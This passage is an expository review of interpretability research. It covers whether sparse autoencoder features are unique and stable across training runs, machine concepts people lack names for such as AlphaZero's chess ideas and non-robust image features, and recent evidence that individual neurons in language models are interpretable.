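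The classical test for uniqueness uses a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them is zero). If two codes of at most *m* directions give the same vector, subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2*m* directions that equals zero. This is impossible if

> spark > 2*m*

Any two of the three directions in the plane are independent, but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. The condition therefore holds for *m* = 1 and fails for *m* = 2. A code can still be unique when the condition fails. In the earlier triangle of legal text, recipes and weather reports, each point lies between only one pair of neighbouring directions, so a code with two positive strengths is unique.

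Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical. An easier quantity is the coherence *μ*, the largest absolute dot product between two different directions. Codes are unique if

> *μ*(2*m* − 1) < 1

Autoencoders of a realistic size can't pass this test. With 40 active latents, *μ* would have to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in a 768-dimensional space include two whose dot product is at least 0.03 in absolute value. The spark condition is much easier to meet, since randomly chosen directions in that space almost certainly have a spark of 769. However, it guarantees uniqueness only for exact reconstructions, so two very different codes could still reconstruct the same activation almost equally well.

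Even when the right code exists, an autoencoder may not find it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders trained on reconstruction alone generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features in a triangle have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because equal strengths on all three features cancel out, so the activation is the same as for strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A search through possible codes could recover those numbers, but the autoencoder can't because its encoder computes each latent from one dot product, which doesn't remove the interference between features.

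### Many dictionaries for the same data

If two features always occur together, with varying strengths, their activations fill part of a plane. Many pairs of directions in that plane then fit the data equally well, even if each pair gives every activation a unique code.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a classical theorem about when this can't happen. Suppose two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of examples exactly, using at most *k* directions for each. Then they must be the same dictionary, apart from the order and scaling of its directions. For a dictionary of *d* directions, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

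> *k* × C(*d*, *k*)²

examples, where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* directions from *d*. For three directions used one at a time, that is nine examples. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, it is more than 10¹⁹⁰. Fewer may be enough in practice, but real autoencoders also never reconstruct activations exactly. As Shi and colleagues point out, such a theorem applies to a real model only if its assumptions hold or another result covers their violation.

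### An impossibility theorem and a way round it

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for imperfect reconstruction and treat the codes and the dictionary separately. Their impossibility theorem shows that two autoencoders can have identical dictionaries and still disagree about which latents are active. The construction is simple:

1. Put two latents along the axes of a plane.
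2. Add two tilted latents in the same plane, such as (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).
3. Every point in the plane now has a code in either pair. For example, (1, 1) is 1 of each axis or about 0.75 of each tilted direction.
4. Given any encoder, we can therefore build another with exactly the same reconstructions that sometimes activates different latents.

So a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. But the dictionary in the formal proof is unusual, because all its directions lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. For the autoencoder above, that would mean 4,096 directions in a 40-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space. Such a dictionary would reconstruct a language model's activations very badly, so we can't infer from the theorem how ambiguous a real dictionary is.

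Nelson and colleagues also proved that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, if both meet four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- Latents that appear in the codes of any two inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. More precisely, any code *z* that uses only those latents must satisfy (1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖² for a small *δ*, where *D* is the dictionary.
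- Latents occur in varied combinations. For each latent, some pairs of inputs have only that latent in common, and no two latents always occur together.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary freely instead of staying in fixed proportions.

The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. (When the researchers later formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and replaced it.)

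They turned the theory into three changes to a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input. They allowed negative strengths, penalised overlap between latents likely to be active together, and let the encoder refine its code in five steps. On artificial data, the changes raised the overlap (intersection over union) between two runs' active latents from 0.11 to 0.997. The results on Pythia-160M were much less tidy:

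| Autoencoder | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| And the overlap penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| And the five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40 means that the two runs agree on about 23 of them. The full method reconstructed the activations best but was no more stable than the ordinary autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The theorem shows that sparse codes are not always arbitrary, but no autoencoder trained on a language model has yet come close to the stability it predicts.

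### Dogs, labradors and the sparsity penalty

Hierarchies of concepts break the third condition. Two pictures of labradors can't have only "labrador" in common, because both also show dogs. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out what an ideal dictionary looks like in such cases, assuming an L1 penalty and strengths that can't be negative.

Suppose a network represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for a labrador, so that a labrador's activations are (1, 1). Two latents that match the network's directions reproduce this vector with a total strength of 2, while a single latent along (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41. The penalty on total strength therefore favours a "labrador" latent that includes the dog direction and a "dog" latent that does not activate for labradors. Researchers call this absorption. In one real example, a latent for words beginning with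 "s" fails to activate on "short" because "short" has its own latent.

In feature splitting, the broad latent disappears altogether. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger autoencoder instead had three separate base64 latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Dorrell proved that an ideal dictionary can't contain a latent that activates only while another is active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. A test of 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 autoencoder found no exceptions on the kind of text used to train it, but some on French and German text and on computer code. So if an autoencoder has no general "dog" latent, this isn't evidence that the network lacks a general dog feature, because the method would have removed the latent anyway.

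The list of latents need not stop changing as the dictionary grows, at least with a penalty on their total strength. Several latents that add up to a vector of length 5 must have a total strength of at least 5, and a single latent pointing in the vector's direction needs exactly 5. With enough latents, the best solution can therefore give every data point its own. It needs fewer if some points lie in the same direction from the centre and can share a latent, or if some are so close to the centre that the penalty makes them not worth encoding.

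### Autoencoders of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768 latents (no cosine similarity above 0.7). Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Adding latents that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstructions worse, because the reconstructions then included the same information twice.

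"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on the network's activations. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from an average of four out of 2,304 smaller parts. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

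A sparsity penalty can produce such compounds even when the underlying properties are independent. An autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. If it instead has nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active, so in a large autoencoder the penalty favours a single latent for "blue square".

The evidence of incompleteness is convincing. The evidence from the meta-SAE is weaker, because it explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions and some of the parts it found are strange (the latent for the Android operating system included "Californian cities"). The meta-SAE's size is also arbitrary, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as atoms than the original latents. Leask and colleagues accept that canonical units may exist, but conclude that training ever larger autoencoders is unlikely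 to find them.

### The same data with another seed

Researchers choose an autoencoder's size deliberately, but the random numbers it starts from should not matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in identical order, changing only these starting values. They matched the latents of each pair to maximize total similarity, once for the directions that latents read and once for the directions they write. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

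Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared only 42% of their latents. A pair trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. The shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Among nine autoencoders, an average of about 35% of each one's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared latents were interpretable, so a clear description does not guarantee that a latent will appear in another run. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its activity well. Its closest partner in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

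The unshared latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing latents that rarely reappeared did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

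Gerasimov and colleagues think that different autoencoder training runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. They illustrated this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The days of the week, which are represented in a circle, might cause the same problem.

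In GPT-2, the unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace from run to run. This is weaker evidence for the explanation than the artificial example, because the subspace is large. By the paper's measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable latents. More training didn't remove the instability, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

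### Can better training make the runs agree?

Song and colleagues reject the pessimistic reading of these results. They matched the latents of two runs, and the pairs' average cosine similarity reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. An average can be high while many pairs match poorly, so this result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose and selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

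The most frequently active latents were much more consistent than the rarest, with an average similarity of 0.96 compared with 0.51. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

The papers disagree about which autoencoders are most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more stable than the older ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders had more latents that activate very rarely, which lower the average stability across all latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU far more stable, with only 0.3% of latents unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar sparsity. ReLU may therefore be more stable partly because it is less accurate.

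Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tried to make training runs agree by putting the latents in a fixed order. Their autoencoder must reconstruct the activations from its first latent alone, then from the first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful latents to the front. On artificial data, the average similarity between the learned directions and the true ones rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, only the leading latents became more stable, and average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than for a similar method that orders latents in groups. Their proof that ordering recovers a single solution assumes that the dictionary is unique apart from its order, so it doesn't cover the harmful case, in which two runs learn different directions.

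A more direct method is to train many autoencoders and keep the latents they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, chose those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't require an unstable dictionary, though the method involves training several autoencoders to get one.

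### Agreement, truth and use

Two training runs can produce different latents even if both recover the true features. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 true features. Each run contained close matches for the true features (an average similarity of 0.95), but the runs were less similar to each other (0.77) because they used their spare latents differently.

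Runs can also agree on something unimportant. Principal component analysis finds the same directions of greatest variance every time, but those directions can mix any number of features. If a direction carries a strong, sparse pattern in the activations, every autoencoder may find it even if the next layer's weights map it to zero and deleting it would change nothing. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle but can't use the circle for arithmetic, which may be a milder real example.

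Researchers therefore need interventions to test whether the network uses a latent. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. They advise researchers to present latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) similarly checks whether removing matched latents from different runs has the same effect on the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11, so a close match in direction doesn't by itself show that two latents have the same effect.

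A decomposition that changes from run to run can still support a stable conclusion. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics. Autoencoders with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks themselves. Similarly, someone who wants to detect harmful text needs only one latent that works, even if another run would have divided the space differently.

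Other uses require a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of proving that a model will never lie by examining all its features. No single autoencoder could support such a proof, because another training run may produce latents that it lacks.

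## Features that people have no name for

Even a complete and stable list of a network's features would be hard to use if people had no words for many of them. Elhage and colleagues allowed for such features when they defined a feature as something a large enough network would give its own neuron. There is some evidence that networks use concepts people already have but didn't expect to find there, concepts people could learn, and concepts people can't grasp at all.

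### Addition with sines and cosines

Addition modulo a prime works like a clock with a prime number of hours, numbered from zero. On a clock with 7 hours, 4 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to do this for the prime 113. The transformer placed each number on a circle and added the angles.

With 7 hours, each hour is 51.4 degrees, so 4 is at the angle *A* = 205.7 degrees and 5 is at *B* = 257.1 degrees. The method represents each number by its cosine and sine, which are about (−0.901, −0.434) for 4 and (−0.223, −0.975) for 5. It then combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

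> cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
>
> sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0.097 + 0.878 = 0.975

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. To choose an answer, the network scores each number by the cosine of the angle between that number's position and 102.9 degrees. The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.62.

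With 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be reliable. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles. On a circle where each number is 14 steps from the previous one, for example, the neighbours score only 0.71.

Mathematicians have known these formulas for centuries, so the concept isn't new, but it was surprising to find it in a network that had learned from examples of sums.

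### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. Their method has four steps:

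1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with several worse ones. Find the sparsest direction in a layer along which the activations are higher throughout the preferred line (or lower, if the plan is to avoid something).
2. Find other positions in which the same direction separates good play from bad. These serve as examples of the concept.
3. Check that the concept is teachable. Train an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and see whether it plays the others better. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
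4. Check that the concept is new. Keep it only if directions from AlphaZero's own games reconstruct it better than directions from grandmasters' games do. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both checks. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being given a name or description for any concept.

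| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the players. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept.

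The trial was very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small to me, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but its cause is less clear. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The researchers had a good control for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. If players who studied random AlphaZero positions improved just as much, the gain would not be evidence that anyone had learned a particular concept.

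### Predictive patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an image with a change, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often alter patterns that help to predict what is in the image. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as glitches. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the most damaging small change to the image, and non-robust if it does not.

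They made two kinds of training set to separate these features, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For the first, they took a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For each picture, they started with a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted it until the resistant classifier's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the original. The result kept the original's label. Anything the resistant classifier ignores came from the random picture, so it should carry no information about the label. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary classifier. They then trained new networks on each set in the usual way:

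| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal test pictures | Accuracy after small adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95% | 4% |
| Rebuilt with the resistant classifier | 85% | 48% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary classifier | 88% | 1% |

When only the pictures were changed, ordinary training produced a much more robust network. This suggests that the original pictures contain non-robust features that networks normally rely on.

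For the second kind of set, they changed a picture of a dog, for example, slightly so that an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". If such a change were spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 colour values, it would alter each by less than 1% of its range. To a person, the label looks wrong. Yet when the new labels were chosen at random, a network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

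Traces of visible features could explain some of that, so a stricter version replaced each label with the next class in the list, which meant the features people could see were always paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned from those features would give new pictures the shifted labels. The trained network did so only 16% of the time and gave the correct label 44% of the time. It also scored 44% on a test set that other researchers had collected separately, so the patterns it had learned weren't peculiar to the original test pictures.

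This is strong evidence that networks learn useful patterns people can't see, but such patterns don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that the second kind exists.

It's also debatable whether non-robust features are beyond human understanding. Someone could write one down as a formula over pixels and program a computer to detect it. But people can't recognise it by looking at a picture, which is how researchers usually decide what a neuron means.

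### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes giving machine concepts new names. Its example is the sentiment unit that OpenAI found in 2017. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches their own idea of sentiment, while a new word would remind them that it may not.

One method is to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector. The training data are pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to prompts that contain the new word. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

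Most of the tests taught the model a human concept. One test asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

Only one test went the other way. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not". In response to the second request, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses. So the word captured something about how Gemma scores responses, though the difference in scores was modest.

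A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked the model, Gemma, to explain its new words. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym seems wrong to an English speaker. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

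For seven simple concepts, the new words reproduced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average, and Gemma's longer descriptions of them reproduced 83%. Those concepts, such as flattery and short answers, already had English names. The results therefore show that a new word can carry a meaning and that a model can often explain it, but they provide little evidence about concepts that have no good English description.

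### Whether networks and people will converge

Some researchers expect the need for new words to shrink. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Ronge and colleagues contrast with more pessimistic views, language models and other cognitive systems converge on concepts similar to ours. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models improve, they increasingly represent the same items as similar, even when one model learns from images and another from text. However, agreement between image and text models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

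Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the opposite. They think the gap narrowed while machines were approaching human performance and will widen as machines surpass it. AlphaZero is evidence for both sides, since it learned many human concepts without human games, and apparently some that humans don't have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien" representations. A more ordinary possibility is that those layers are close to choosing a move and no longer need a general description of the board.

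Even when different networks learn the same feature, people may not recognise it. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, the ones that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for a different network. This suggests that different networks find many of the same patterns, which people can't see.

I expect a network's features to overlap most with human concepts where the network has roughly the same information as people and has to make the same distinctions. Elsewhere it may group things differently than we do, as with the neuron that seems to respond to a V shape in both cats and cars.

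### What short descriptions miss

We can't settle this by counting units that have good English descriptions, because the usual methods favour concepts that English can express. If no short description predicts a unit's activations, the unit scores badly, and researchers may call it polysemantic or leave it out. If a description fits by chance, the unit gets the wrong name.

The modular addition network shows how this could happen. Suppose a unit computes the cosine for the circle on which each number moves 14 steps. It activates most strongly for 0, 8, 105, 16 and 97, and it activates above 0.7 for exactly the numbers that leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 8. Although the unit computes one simple function, a describer might write "multiples of 8", which covers about half of these numbers, or conclude that the unit responds to two unrelated groups.

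Ronge and colleagues add that automatic descriptions could hide how much a unit's activation depends on context. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and allowing sets of examples, formulas or short programs as descriptions would reduce the bias towards English.

### The part that autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder is trained without names for features, so a nameless feature that is sparse and lies along one direction can get its own latent as easily as "Colorado" can. Unnamed features therefore needn't be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, such as the 11% of the variance that Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK autoencoders left unexplained.

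Familiar concepts can also end up in the error. If a feature has a strength of 5 and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 4.5, the missing 0.5 is part of the error even though the feature has a latent and a name. Rare features may be missing because the dictionary was too small, and features that don't lie along a line may be only partly reconstructed.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error has structure, and some of it matters to the model. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than adding a random error of the same size did. Later that year, Joshua Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict about half of the error vector from the original activations. Neither result establishes whether the structure consists of concepts, named or otherwise. Even a small share of the variance may matter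 a great deal, as the nearly invisible patterns in images do.

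## The case for returning to neurons as the unit of analysis

A layer's neurons still contain whatever a sparse autoencoder leaves out, because they are the layer's own computation. But researchers gave up on them, mostly because single neurons looked unreadable and explanations seemed to need far too many of them. Between November 2025 and November 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic challenged both beliefs. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, first studied how many neurons an explanation needs.

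### Tracing a circuit through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the strength of the preference, *m*, as the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one.

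To test a circuit, they let its neurons work normally and held every other neuron at its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

> (*m* with only the circuit working − *m* with no neurons working) / (*m* for the whole model − *m* with no neurons working)

Suppose *m* is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 with every neuron held at its average, and 3.65 with only the circuit's neurons running normally. The faithfulness is then 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, holding the circuit's neurons at their averages and letting the rest run normally. If *m* is 0.85 in that test, the score is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. A good circuit scores close to 1 on the first test and close to 0 on the reverse.

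Testing every possible circuit would take forever, so they estimated each neuron's importance from 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural:

> importance = (activation − activation on the paired sentence) × slope

The slope is how much *m* changes for each unit of activation. It is hard to estimate because networks are nonlinear. If a neuron's gate value is 2, Swish outputs 1.76. The slope of Swish at that point is 1.09, so multiplying the slope by the gate value attributes 2.18 to the gate value, which is more than the whole output. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points, each of which needs a separate pass through the network.

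Arora and colleagues used RelP instead, which treats the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in Swish as a constant. For a gate value of 2, that constant is 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 gives Swish's output of 1.76. When a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP gives each half the credit. With these simplifications, one pass is enough. The researchers used the simplified network only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

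Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the activations of MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had usually used the MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. With integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity privileges the neurons' axes, while nothing in the layer privileges the coordinates of its output. A single important neuron spreads its effect over thousands of those coordinates, so a circuit would have to include a great many of them to reproduce it. Some of the earlier evidence against neurons may therefore have come from examining the layer's output instead of the neurons' activations.

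With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. These circuits were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder latents, even though the autoencoder circuits had the advantage of including the reconstruction error, which can carry anything the latents miss. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without the paired sentences, which matters because few interesting behaviours can be captured in neatly paired sentences. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

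But matching subjects to verbs is one of the simplest things a language model does. The attention layers also worked normally throughout the test, so the circuit doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the position where the model predicts the verb.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, so Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons made sense by giving the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had studied such questions in another model, using learned dictionaries in place of the MLP layers, and found separate steps for working out "Texas" and then "Austin".

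After Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 neurons in Llama passed the importance threshold for the Dallas question. Using automated descriptions from Transluce, they picked out 23 of these and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state", which left it unchanged. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

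One neuron in the "say a capital" group had the description "'is' when referring to state capitals." Changing this neuron alone could make the model answer with the state ("Texas") instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

This is good evidence that some neurons have recognisable roles in a chain of reasoning. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions were meaningful. Some also fit their group names only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

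Neurons with large causal effects may be easier to interpret. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B that took about 20 hours, found that these neurons often had clear roles, such as tracking a person or place. These patterns were not visible in the full population of neurons.

### What the 90% counts

Neurons chosen for their effect on one answer may not be typical. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B looked at neurons in general and found that about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By comparison, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

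The figures depend a great deal on whether weak activations are counted. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counted only strong activations would conclude that each neuron represents one thing, while someone who included the weak ones might conclude that it represents several.

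Even a "strong" activation can be defined in more than one way. Suppose one token in 100,000 is about the Titanic. If strong activations are those above the 97th percentile, they include 3,000 of every 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them unrelated to the ship. If strong activations are those above half the neuron's maximum, they might include only the Titanic token. Cammarata is wary of using the same cut-off for all neurons and would rather take each neuron's natural range into account.

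Imperfect tools can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until Cammarata's team noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool hadn't revealed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

For strong activations in small samples that the team studied more closely, Cammarata puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. This share includes poles with two related jobs, so it matches the original 90% and 7% combined and doesn't show that restricting the audit to strong activations raised the figure from 90%. All these figures count poles rather than neurons, so a neuron with an unrelated job on each side of zero would contribute two clean poles.

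Cammarata included a score because early readers wanted a rough number, but doesn't think its exact value matters much. That is reasonable for a working hypothesis, but most people remember the number, and nobody outside the team can reproduce it without a fixed rule for what counts as one job.

### Sorting activations by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues tried to make the counting less subjective. For each of a neuron's activations, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar traces into what they call modes. Because the grouping depends on the neuron's role in the computation, a mode can include passages that look unrelated and leave out others on the same subject.

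Most of the neurons Tigges and colleagues studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one mode, or several with one responsible for the overwhelming majority of the effect. The rest usually had a few modes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but argue that the important activations of most neurons have a short description.

This is a better definition of a job than "things that seem related to a person", but it still requires some judgement, because the number of modes depends on how similar two traces must be to count as the same. Weighting modes by their effect can also make a rare mode, such as the Colorado neuron's mode for tornadoes, look negligible even if it is decisive whenever it occurs.

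The study includes random-direction baselines because random directions have looked meaningful before. If they also had only one or two modes, the tidy result would be a product of the grouping method. But this is a fairly easy test for neurons to pass, because a random direction mixes every neuron in a layer and so should inherit causes and effects from many of them. Comparing neurons with latents from a good autoencoder, traced and grouped in the same way, would be a harder test.

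### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues next had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A separate judge model received only the description and had to predict what the neuron would do.

The judge could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since even the description "American states" would do well for the Colorado neuron. Using passages about Utah and Wyoming instead of random text would be a better test.

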